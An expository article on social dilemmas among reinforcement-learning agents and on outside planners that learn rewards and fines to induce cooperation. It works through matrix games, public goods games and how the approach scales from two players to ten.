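# Incentives for cooperation in groups of learning agents: from two players to many

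## Social dilemmas, learning agents and incentives set from outside

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant has a reason to act selfishly, although all of them would do better if nobody did. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses climate policy as an example. Each country's emissions make little difference on their own, so each has an incentive to leave the cuts to the rest, and if every country reasons this way, nobody makes them. Most research on social dilemmas has been about people, but they also arise among computer programs that learn from experience. A program that gradually adjusts its behaviour towards whatever brought it more reward will drift towards the selfish choice whenever that choice brings more reward.

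One remedy is to leave the programs as they are and add an outside planner that rewards and punishes them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) presents a method for the planner to learn which rewards and punishments bring about cooperation, and tests it mostly on pairs of players. Larger groups raise difficulties that pairs do not, and explaining them requires some game theory and a little machine learning.

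### Two players: greed and fear

The simplest social dilemmas are matrix games, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In a symmetric game, each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (for "sucker").

Baumann and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating alone (R > S), and an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited (R > (T + S)/2). The fourth condition is that players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear, P − S, is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* stresses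 that both words refer to differences between payoffs, not states of mind, which matters here because the players are programs.

The table shows three standard games with the payoffs that Baumann and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
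| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both favour defection. Chicken has greed without fear. It is named after two drivers who race towards each other, where each would like the other to swerve but a crash is the worst result for both. Greed has to stay below 1 in this version, because at T = 4 the players would do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other as by cooperating, and the third condition would fail. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. This game has fear without greed, because neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, but one who doubts the partner has reason to go for the hare.

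The last column of the table lists Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If sᵢ\* is player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ\* is everyone else's and uᵢ is player i's payoff, then uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ. Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have one more equilibrium beyond those listed, in which the players choose at random with particular probabilities. A dominant strategy is one that does best whatever the others do. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The other two games have no dominant strategy because the better choice depends on what the partner does.

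### Groups: the public goods game

For more than two players the usual model is the public goods game, in which each player may pay for a benefit that everyone shares, payers or not. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) treats it as the paradigmatic multi-player game in its field. Each of N players either pays a cost c into a common pool or pays nothing. A factor r multiplies the pool, and all N players receive equal shares of the result. If k players contribute, then in the formulas of Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, the payoffs are:

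- for a defector, rkc/N;
- for a contributor, rkc/N − c.

Every player therefore receives r/N of each unit that anyone contributes, including their own. A player who contributes c gets back rc/N, a net loss of c(1 − r/N), however many others contribute. If r is less than N, contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy. But if r is greater than 1, everyone earns (r − 1)c when all contribute and zero when none do. The game is a social dilemma when r lies between 1 and N.

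With ten players, c = 1 and r = 3, each player earns 2 if all contribute. A single defector among nine contributors earns 2.7, and a single contributor among nine defectors loses 0.7. The private loss from contributing is 0.7 in both cases. With the same r, it would be only 0.25 for four players and 0.97, nearly the whole contribution, for a hundred. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) contains a general form of this result, in which the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of players if r is fixed. But if r rises in proportion to N, as it would for a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for another, r/N stays constant and so does the private loss.

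With two players and r between 1 and 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed and fear both equal c(1 − r/2). Hauert and McAvoy note that, in an unstructured population, one round of the N-player game is equivalent to every player playing a two-player game of this sort with each of the N − 1 others. This equivalence requires r to be constant. If r rises with the number of contributors, the game can become a group version of the Stag Hunt, and if r falls, it can become a group version of Chicken.

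### An agent with one number

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In policy-gradient learning the policy depends on adjustable numbers, and the agent repeatedly shifts these numbers a little in the direction that raises its expected payoff. The players of Baumann and colleagues have just one such number, θ, which sets the probability x of cooperating:

x = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

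At θ = 0 the agent cooperates half the time (x = 0.5). Large positive values of θ bring x close to 1, and large negative values bring it close to 0. In the experiments both players started at x = 0.25, or θ ≈ −1.1.

An agent can find the right direction by trial and error. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyse, makes whichever action the agent has just taken more likely, in proportion to the payoff that followed. Write η for the size of the learning step. In the one-number case, an agent that cooperated and earned u raises θ by ηu(1 − x), and an agent that defected and earned u lowers θ by ηux. Since cooperation happens with probability x and defection with probability 1 − x, the average change is

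η x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D),

where U_C and U_D are the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting. Only the sign of the bracket decides which way the agent moves. The factor x(1 − x) affects speed alone: it is largest at x = 0.5 and shrinks as the agent settles into one action.

At the first training step in the table's Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner cooperates with probability 0.25, so cooperating earns the agent 0.75 on average and defecting earns 1.75. The difference is −1, so with η = 0.01 the agent lowers θ by about 0.002. The partner is in the same position and does the same. Training consists of thousands of such steps.

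### Why these learners defect

In a two-player game the difference between the two average payoffs has a simple form. If the partner cooperates with probability y, then

U_C − U_D = −[y × greed + (1 − y) × fear].

This rearranges the gradient that Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, derive for any game with two players and two actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma greed and fear are both positive, so the expression is negative for every y, and each player's probability of cooperating falls whatever the other does. With the payoffs above, each player earns 1.5 on average at the start and close to 1 at the end. Each step improves the outcome for the agent that takes it, given what the partner is doing at the time, but neither agent's update contains a term for what would happen if both changed together. Singh and colleagues also prove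 that if the strategies of two such gradient learners converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one in this game.

In the other two games the outcome depends on y. For the Stag Hunt the expression is 2y − 1, so cooperation increases only if the partner already cooperates more than half the time. Two players who both start at 0.25 end up defecting, while two who start at 0.6 end up fully cooperating. For Chicken the expression is 1 − 1.5y, so each player moves towards cooperation when the other cooperates less than two thirds of the time, and towards defection when the other cooperates more than that. A small difference between the players therefore grows until one cooperates and the other exploits this by defecting.

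The experiments fit this arithmetic. Baumann and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs without a planner. After 4000 rounds, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004% in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and the players' joint payoff was about 2 in each, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. In Chicken, mutual cooperation was also rare, at 3.7%, but the joint payoff was 5.44. This is close to the 5.5 that one defector and one cooperator earn together, so the typical failure in Chicken was one player exploiting the other, not mutual defection.

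The public goods game behaves like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because U_C − U_D equals −c(1 − r/N) whatever the others do, so every learner moves towards contributing nothing. Russell and colleagues prove a similar result about the average course of learning in whole populations that play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. The population converges to pure defection from any initial spread of cooperation rates, whether agents keep their partners or always switch to new ones. The refinements in modern algorithms make learning steadier, but each agent still maximises its own return. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), independent learners therefore often end in mutual defection unless something modifies their rewards.

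Learning agents often end up defecting, but there are exceptions. Russell and colleagues show that cooperation can grow if pairs stay together only when both cooperated, provided that agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) describe another exception in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each has two probabilities of cooperating instead of one: one for after its partner cooperated and one for after its partner defected. Cooperating now can therefore earn cooperation later. In a simulated population of 2500 agents with identical learning rates, everyone still ended up defecting. When learning rates varied between agents, the population settled on a strategy that always returns cooperation (small errors aside) and forgives some defections, with payoffs close to the best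 possible.

This may not help small groups much. In populations of ten, only a small to intermediate share of simulations reached cooperation across much of the range that Wolfe and Plotkin tried. Random noise in the learning steps also restored cooperation in their large populations, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still defected. Purely selfish learners can therefore escape the dilemma if they have memory and suitable partners. An agent whose strategy is a single number and who cannot choose its partners has neither, so the payoffs determine whether it cooperates.

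### Changing the payoffs

One response is to build different agents, such as ones that give some weight to the group's average payoff or take account of how others learn. That requires control over how every agent works, which is hard to get when the agents belong to different owners. Mechanism design changes the game instead. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2007) defines it as the art of formulating a game's rules to reach a specific outcome, and dates the theory to work that the economist Leonid Hurwicz began in the 1960s. Baumann gives the police and the courts as everyday examples, since they penalize violence without necessarily making people gentler.

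For the games in this section, the change consists of rewards or punishments added to the game's own payoffs. Suppose each cooperator receives an extra s and each defector loses f. R and S then rise by s, while T and P fall by f, so greed and fear both shrink by s + f. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the table, both equal 1 without incentives, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy when s + f exceeds 1. The learner that drifted into defection will now drift into cooperation, with no change to its learning rule. In the public goods game, s + f must exceed c(1 − r/N) for cooperation to dominate, which is 0.7 per player in the ten-player example.

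The incentives are easy to calculate for someone who knows the game, sees what every agent does and has the money to pay for them. It matters a great deal who provides them, and there are three arrangements to distinguish.

**An outside planner** aims to raise social welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs with the incentives left out. It is not a player and has no payoff of its own in the game. The planner of Baumann and colleagues observes the players' actions, gives them incentives, and learns how large to make these by anticipating how they will change each player's next learning step. The players don't have to give anything up to provide the incentives, unless the planner funds its rewards from fines.

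**Players who reward and punish each other.** Each player can spend some of its own payoff to raise or lower another's. Spending to lower another player's payoff is usually called peer punishment. The players themselves decide on the incentives and pay for them, and each has a reason to let somebody else do the punishing, a problem known as second-order free-riding. Baumann and colleagues left this arrangement for future work, suggesting mechanisms that would let players better punish defectors or reward cooperators.

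In pool punishment, the players pay in advance into a fund, which a common body uses to punish defectors on their behalf, much like a police force funded by taxes. To a defector, this body may look just like an outside planner, but its budget depends on the players' willingness to pay before anyone knows whether there will be defectors.

Human institutions often blur these distinctions, and none is certain to work. Baumann reviews research on shared resources and reports that neither state control nor private ownership has reliably prevented overuse. The arrangements that lasted best developed locally and had clear rules about who belonged to the community, with penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence.

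## The two-player scheme: a planner that anticipates how agents learn

The planner of Baumann and colleagues starts with no information about which incentives work, and over many rounds it adjusts how much it gives or takes. Baumann wanted to keep conflicts between future artificial agents from escalating, because escalation could be a serious security risk in safety-critical systems.

### Why ordinary trial and error fails

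If its payments were unlimited, the planner could simply pay each player the sum of what all the others earned. Each player's total reward would then equal social welfare, so all players would pursue the same goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), this would cost 3 per player in every round of mutual cooperation, as much as each player earns from the game. A planner that wants to spend less has to find smaller incentives that still lead the players to cooperate.

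The players learn by trial and error. The planner cannot learn what to pay them in this way, by repeating payments that came before high welfare, because the players have already acted when it pays them. If both defect, welfare in that round is 2 whether the planner fines them 2 each or pays them 2 each, because social welfare leaves the incentives out. Comparing welfare across rounds would therefore show no effect of the payments. They matter only because they change what the players learn from the round, and so how the players act later.

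*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same obstacle for players who reward each other. In its example, one player can earn 10 by going through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever at a cost of 1. Paying the other player 2 to pull it would be worthwhile. But standard reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow within the same episode (one complete play of the game), while the other player's behaviour changes only after many learning steps, usually over many episodes. The payer may therefore never get feedback on whether the payment helped. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a central planner trained by standard methods has significant difficulties even in small games.

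### The look-ahead rule

Baumann and colleagues solve this by having the planner predict the players' next learning step. They took the idea from LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2017 algorithm in which a player anticipates how its opponent will learn and uses that prediction for its own benefit. The planner instead uses its prediction to benefit the group.

Write Vᵢ for player i's expected payoff from the game and Vᵢᵖ for the expected incentive that the planner adds. Social welfare V is the sum of all the Vᵢ. The symbol ∇ᵢ stands for the gradient with respect to player i's parameters θᵢ, which is simply a rate of change if the player has only one parameter. The rule assumes that each player climbs the gradient of its total reward with a step size ηᵢ:

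Δθᵢ = ηᵢ (∇ᵢVᵢ + ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)

The game determines the first term in the bracket, and the planner controls the second. Instead of current welfare, the planner maximises welfare as it will be after all players have taken this step. If the steps are small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θ_N + Δθ_N) ≈ V(θ₁, …, θ_N) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV

The expansion estimates future welfare by starting from current welfare and adding, for each player, the distance the player moves times the effect on the group's welfare per unit of distance. It leaves out any extra effect of several players moving at once, which is negligible for small steps.

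The planner's own parameters, θ_p, now have something to act on. They don't appear in V or in Vᵢ, but they do appear in Vᵢᵖ and therefore in Δθᵢ. Taking the gradient with respect to θ_p leaves

Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇_p∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) · ∇ᵢV,

and the planner changes θ_p by a small step in this direction. Of the factors in the sum, ηᵢ is how far player i moves for a given push. The mixed derivative ∇_p∇ᵢVᵢᵖ measures how a change in the planner's parameters alters that push. The last factor, ∇ᵢV, is what the group as a whole gains or loses when player i moves. The rule therefore strengthens an incentive to the extent that it pushes players in a direction that raises everyone's combined payoff.

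A planner with a single parameter shows how this works. Suppose it pays s for every act of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the players cooperate with probabilities x and y. Expected welfare is then 2 + 2x + 2y, so that each act of cooperation adds 2 to welfare although it costs the cooperator 1. The first player expects sx from the planner. For the one-number players of the experiments, x changes with θ at the rate x(1 − x), so the planner's push is s·x(1 − x) and its mixed derivative is x(1 − x). The effect on the group is 2x(1 − x). For two players who cooperate equally often, the planner's gradient is

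4η x²(1 − x)²,

or about 0.0014 at x = 0.25 and η = 0.01. This is positive, so the planner raises s. Once s exceeds 1, the players' own learning turns towards cooperation.

The gradient in this example does not depend on s, which means that the planner would keep raising the reward long after it had become sufficient. Baumann and colleagues restrain it in two ways. They cap the incentive for each player, and they subtract a cost from the planner's objective:

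α‖Vᵖ‖₂

Here Vᵖ is the list of expected incentives for all players, ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and α is the weight on the cost. Fines count as a cost just as rewards do, so the planner doesn't profit from them. As written, though, the cost depends on each player's average incentive, so rewards and fines for the same player that cancel out on average would add nothing to it.

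### With less information

In its basic form, the rule requires the planner to know the players' parameters and exactly how expected payoffs depend on them. Baumann and colleagues describe two ways to relax this requirement.

If the exact payoff functions are unavailable, the planner can estimate the gradients from play, much as REINFORCE does for a single agent. Let πᵢ be the probability that player i assigned to the action it took, π_p the planner's probability for the incentives it chose, Rᵢᵖ the incentive that player i received and R the players' joint payoff from the game. The estimate replaces the last two factors of the rule with averages over observed rounds:

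Σᵢ ηᵢ E[∇_p log π_p · ∇ᵢ log πᵢ · Rᵢᵖ] · E[∇ᵢ log πᵢ · R]

The first average shows how the planner's parameters affect the link between player i's actions and its incentives. To estimate this, the planner has to vary its payments at random so that it has different payments to compare. The second average shows whether joint payoffs tend to be higher when player i cooperates. Both averages are noisy when they come from few rounds, and multiplying them combines the noise.

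This version still uses the players' parameters, which appear in πᵢ. In adversarial settings agents may have reason to conceal these, so the other variant infers them from behaviour. The planner assumes a form for each player's policy and chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. This is easy for a player with one parameter. If it cooperated in 30 of 100 rounds, the best estimate is x = 0.3, or θ ≈ −0.85. But the player keeps learning as it plays, so old rounds are out of date, and an estimate from only the latest rounds is imprecise. Baumann and colleagues gave the formula for this variant but left experiments with it to future work.

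### Results in the three matrix games

In the main experiments, Baumann and colleagues added a planner to the 4000-round runs described earlier and left the players unchanged. The planner's policy was a single-layer neural network, and it could reward or punish each player by at most 3. All step sizes were 0.01, and the cost parameter α was 0.0002. The planner had access to the exact payoff functions unless stated otherwise. The table compares results with and without a planner, again averaged over ten runs, with joint payoffs (at most 6) in brackets.

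| Mutual cooperation | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without planner | 0.004% (2.02) | 3.7% (5.44) | 0.004% (2.00) |
| With planner | 98.7% (5.98) | 99.0% (6.00) | 99.1% (5.96) |
| 4000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% (2.60) | 53.8% (5.73) | 99.6% (5.99) |

The planner produced almost complete cooperation in each game, and the results varied little between runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear, calculated with the incentives included, soon fell below zero, so the players no longer faced a social dilemma.

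The outcome after the planner stopped depended on whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the game itself. In the Stag Hunt, where it is, the players kept cooperating without further payments, so a temporary planner with a limited budget is enough in such a game. The players went back to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium in Chicken either, but the results there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points across runs. The 53.8% was probably measured while cooperation was still declining, because each player still gains by defecting against a partner who mostly cooperates. The loss of welfare was small in any case.

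### From reward to punishment

During training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection. Baumann and colleagues explain this change by noting that rewarding cooperation requires less intervention than punishing defection if, and only if, cooperation is the less common action. The planner has to give a reward every time somebody cooperates, but it punishes only when somebody defects.

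The single-parameter example lets us quantify this. A fine of f for each defection pushes the players towards cooperation exactly as hard as a reward of the same size, so both have the same benefit in the planner's gradient, but their costs differ. The following figures give the benefit and cost of a small increase in the incentive, in units of 0.0001, for a planner that uses only one of the two, with the step size and cost parameter of the experiments.

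| Cooperation rate | Benefit of either | Cost of reward | Cost of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.14 |

When agents cooperate 25% of the time, the reward and the fine are both worth their cost, and the reward costs a third as much as the fine. At 95%, the reward costs three times its benefit, while the fine costs only about a sixth of its benefit. A planner that follows the gradient will therefore cut its rewards and keep its fines.

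This lets the planner sustain cooperation with little intervention. As defection became rare in the experiment, the planner rarely had to act, and the amount it added or took away per round approached zero. But the players still needed the incentive, because they returned to defecting after it was switched off. A planner that no longer intervenes may therefore look unnecessary even when only the prospect of punishment sustains cooperation.

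### Redistribution and estimated gradients

Baumann and colleagues also tested a revenue-neutral planner, which can only move rewards between the players, and the variant that estimates gradients from play. The table gives mutual cooperation for each version, followed by the average amount of incentives per round.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, unrestricted | 98.7%; 0.77 | 99.0%; 0.41 | 99.1%; 0.45 |
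| Exact, revenue-neutral | 91.4%; 0.61 | 98.9%; 0.31 | 69.2%; 0.19 |
| Estimated, unrestricted | 61.3%; 3.31 | 52.2%; 2.65 | 96.0%; 4.89 |

Redistribution worked best in Chicken and worst in the Stag Hunt. The authors hypothesize that in Chicken the planner mainly has to prevent one player from exploiting the other, which a transfer from the defector to the cooperator does. In the Stag Hunt, such exploitation is already unattractive. The most effective intervention there would be to make mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, but redistribution cannot do this for both players at once.

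This explanation may be incomplete. If the planner transfers t from the defector to the cooperator whenever the two act differently, greed and fear both fall by t. A transfer of slightly more than 1 would therefore make cooperation dominant in the Stag Hunt too, and the cap allowed transfers of up to 3. The planner seems to have found this solution in only some runs. The standard deviation in this condition was 45.3 percentage points, which fits seven runs with almost full cooperation and three with almost none.

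The look-ahead rule may explain this. Expected welfare in the Stag Hunt is 2 + 4xy, so one player's cooperation raises welfare only if the other also cooperates. If both players slide into defection before the transfers are large enough, ∇ᵢV approaches zero and the planner gets almost no learning signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperating adds 2 to welfare whatever the other player does. The unrestricted planner faced the same problem in the Stag Hunt, but it could also adjust payments after mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which may have let it act in time.

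Estimated gradients led to less cooperation in all three games and to much higher spending, from about four times as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma to eleven times in the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that cooperation fell least in the Stag Hunt because a good outcome can arise there even under imperfect incentives. The spending figure supports this reading. The Stag Hunt needs no incentives once both players cooperate, but the planner evidently hadn't learned when to stop, and it paid or took 4.89 per round out of the 6 that the cap allowed for two players.

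The drop from 98.7% to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma matters in practice because a planner outside the laboratory would rarely know the exact payoff functions. The players were also as simple as possible, each with one parameter and one decision.

### The Coin Game

Baumann's thesis contains a harder test, the Coin Game. A red and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid, where red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour. If both agents take every coin they can, half of the coins they collect have the wrong colour, and their gains and losses average out to zero.

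Cooperation here is a pattern of movement over many steps, and the planner has to work out which moves to reward. Each episode lasted 100 steps, and both agents had neural networks with a hidden layer of 64 units. The planner saw the grid and all actions, and it still had access to the learners' exact value functions. Baumann limited incentives to 1 per step and took several measures to stabilise the planner's training, such as forcing it to explore and clipping its largest learning signals.

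Five runs of 250,000 episodes gave mixed results, and Baumann calls the training process brittle. Joint rewards were at least somewhat above zero, and the agents took coins of their own colour more than half the time, but some runs produced only a little cooperation and none reached full cooperation. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes. One agent often earned much more than the other, and in one run an agent earned far less than the zero it could have expected without a planner. Baumann is unsure why one agent earned more, but suggests that the planner may have rewarded or punished agents for picking up coins of any colour, which would lead one of them to collect more coins overall.

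The low cap may have contributed. A fine of 1 only cancels the gain from taking a coin of the wrong colour, so fines alone could not make taking one unprofitable. The planner would have had to combine them with rewards at other times. In the matrix games, by contrast, the cap was three times the incentive needed.

Other methods have done better in this game or a version of it, which suggests that the problem came more from the planner's training than from the game. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), agents that anticipate each other's learning came close to the maximum average reward of one third per time step on the same small grid, without a planner. They cooperated conditionally and defected against an opponent that always defected.

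Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did use an outside party, a "principal" that recommends an action to each agent and pays it for complying. The payments are meant to make compliance the best choice whatever the other agent does. On a seven-by-seven grid, joint rewards matched those of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just above 30% of social welfare. The results held when new agents learned from scratch under the principal's finished payment policy. Spending the same budget as a fixed share of welfare worked much less well, so directing payments to the right situations was important. However, the dilemma was milder in this version, because agents earned only 0.2 for a coin of the wrong colour and taking one did not penalise the other agent.

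### What the scheme assumes

The two-player results rest on assumptions about what the planner sees, how the players learn and what the planner is for.

The planner sees every action and knows who took it. In a matrix game, this is one bit per player per round, showing whether the player cooperated or defected. Baumann and colleagues named larger groups and games without full observability as future work. They had run only one test with a larger group, which had ten players.

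The players are gradient learners who treat the incentives as given. If a player learns by another method, or with a step size the planner doesn't know, the planner may mispredict the size or direction of the player's step. The central planner that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021 also requires gradient learners, although it learns from updates the players have actually made.

The planner rewards cooperation while it is rare and stops when it becomes common, so a more sophisticated player who understood this would have a reason to cooperate only occasionally, to keep receiving rewards. The one-parameter players cannot do this because they respond only to the current incentives. Ivanov and colleagues make the related criticism that this line of work does not count the planner as a player, so nobody has analysed the equilibria of the larger game that includes it.

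Finally, the planner is benevolent only because V was chosen to be social welfare. A planner could use the same rule to steer the players towards any other goal that depends on their behaviour. Even a planner that maximises social welfare ignores how the players share it. An outcome like the Coin Game run in which one agent fell well below zero counts as an improvement if the other agent gains more than the first loses.

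## From two players to ten: the planner's signal and its bill

Baumann and colleagues tested their planner on only one group larger than two, in a ten-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. As in the two-player game, each player earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Between these extremes, the payoff for each action rises linearly with the number of other players who cooperate. All ten players started with a cooperation probability of 0.25. They learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present but ended in mutual defection without it.

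The paper concludes from this test that the approach "scales easily to multi-agent social dilemmas", but it also leaves such games to future work. Baumann repeated both statements in the 2022 thesis. The test shows that the planner can handle ten players at once, but how much that adds to the two-player results depends on the game.

### Ten copies of one problem

Suppose k of a player's nine partners cooperate. The player earns k/3 by cooperating and 1 + k/3 by defecting, so defecting always earns 1 more. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives each of the nine others 1/3, so the group gains 2 overall. If K players cooperate in total, social welfare is 10 + 2K. In the two-player game it is 2 + 2K, with the same private loss and the same gain for the group. The only difference is that the benefit of 3 goes to one partner instead of being split among nine.

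A fixed fine of slightly more than 1 for each defection therefore makes cooperation the better choice for every player, whatever the others do. The planner also learns faster in the larger group if it gives all cooperators the same reward, because the look-ahead rule then adds up an identical term for each player. Its gradient at the start is about 0.007 instead of 0.0014.

This makes the test easy. It could not reveal problems that arise when a player's best choice depends on what the others do, as in games where cooperation is beneficial only if enough players cooperate. The planner also saw every action and, under the paper's default settings, knew the exact payoff functions. Baumann and colleagues report cooperation rates for the ten players, but not how much the planner spent.

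### The incentive each player needs

The way the game was scaled from two players to ten also kept the required incentive small. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is a public goods game with a contribution of c = 4 and a multiplier of r = 1.5, plus a fixed payment of 1 to everyone. The ten-player version corresponds to c = 4/3 and r = 2.5. Keeping the original c and r with ten players makes the game harder.

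| | Two players | Ten players, as tested | Ten players, c = 4 and r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if all cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each player's payoff if all defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lone defector | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Lone cooperator | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Private gain from defecting | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Gain for the group from one more cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last column, a fine has to exceed 3.4. The planner in the main two-player experiments could give or take at most 3 per player, so under the same cap it would have to combine fines with rewards. The pull towards defection would also be 3.4 times as strong, leaving the planner less time to learn before the players settle into defecting.

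If r = 1.6, the minimum fine in a public goods game, c(1 − r/N), is 0.2c for two players, 0.84c for ten and 0.984c for a hundred. Most of the increase happens between two and ten players, and the minimum fine stays below c however large the group gets.

Rewards of the same size are harder to finance. Full cooperation at r = 1.6 raises each player's payoff by 0.6c, but with ten players each cooperator needs a reward of at least 0.84c. With more than four players, rewarding everyone costs more than cooperation produces. The planner then needs outside money or a fee that all players pay regardless of what they do.

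### A constant effect in growing noise

Group size matters more for a planner that has to estimate its gradients from play. In the ten-player test, one agent's decision still changes welfare by 2, but welfare also varies with the decisions of the nine others. The standard deviation of welfare grows with the square root of the number of players. At a cooperation probability of 0.25, it is about 1.2 with two players and 2.7 with ten.

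To find out what player i's cooperation is worth, the planner can compare the rounds in which i cooperated with those in which i defected. After M rounds, the standard error of this comparison is about

2√((N − 1)/M).

To make the error half as large as the effect, the planner needs about 4(N − 1) rounds, which is four for two players, 36 for ten and almost 400 for a hundred. The planner can assess all players from the same rounds, but a longer sample contains more outdated behaviour.

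The estimate in the paper is noisier than this because it multiplies player i's term by the whole joint payoff rather than by the payoff's deviation from its average. At the start, the true value is 0.375 in both games, but a single-round estimate has a standard deviation of 1.8 with two players and 7.0 with ten. Subtracting the average payoff first is a standard remedy and would reduce these to 0.6 and 1.2.

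Estimated gradients had already weakened cooperation in the two-player games. Baumann and colleagues report no ten-player run with estimated gradients, but one would probably have gone worse with the same number of rounds per step.

The players don't have this problem, because they learn from their own payoffs. In a pair, the partner's choice changes a player's payoff by 3. In the group of ten, each of the nine partners changes it by only 1/3, and their choices partly cancel out. The standard deviation in a player's payoff due to the others' choices therefore falls from 1.3 to 0.4.

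When all agents instead learn from one shared reward, as in much research on teams, the other agents add noise to each agent's gradient estimate. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) splits the variance of that estimate into a part from the agent's own exploration and N − 1 parts from the other agents. The total grows in proportion to N, so the number of samples needed to keep the error constant also grows with N. In an older example from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), each of N agents chooses between two actions, and the probability that a learning step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with N. The expected gradient in that example shrinks as the group grows, whereas the effect of one agent in the ten-player test stays at 2.

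Teams of language-model agents show the same pattern. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares shared reward with an estimate of how the outcome would change if one agent were removed. For one role, this estimate had 41% as much noise as shared reward in teams of three, 15% in teams of six and 9% in teams of nine. In teams of nine, agents that learned from the individual estimate did better than copies that learned from shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a less noisy signal did not improve training, so the noise in shared reward may only become a serious problem in larger teams.

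The noise doesn't have to grow with the group. In *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the learning method returns to a decision, tries several alternatives and observes how each turns out. The noise then depends on the number of trials and on how much the results vary after that decision, but not on the number of agents. In the ten-player test, a planner that could replay a round with one player's action changed would see a difference of exactly 2, with no noise. But replaying requires a simulator or control over the players, and a planner that deals with other people's agents may have neither.

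### Counting cooperators instead of listing profiles

An action profile lists what every player did. If each of N players has two possible actions, there are 2ᴺ profiles, which means 4 for two players, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Formally, the planner of Baumann and colleagues specifies an incentive for each player in every profile. A table of these incentives for ten players would contain 10,240 numbers.

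If the players are interchangeable, the planner can treat them alike. Each player's incentive depends only on what that player did and how many others cooperated, which takes 20 numbers for ten players and 200 for a hundred. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) uses the same simplification, describing a population of N players by the number of cooperators, which gives N + 1 states. In the ten-player test, a single number is enough because the same fine works in every state.

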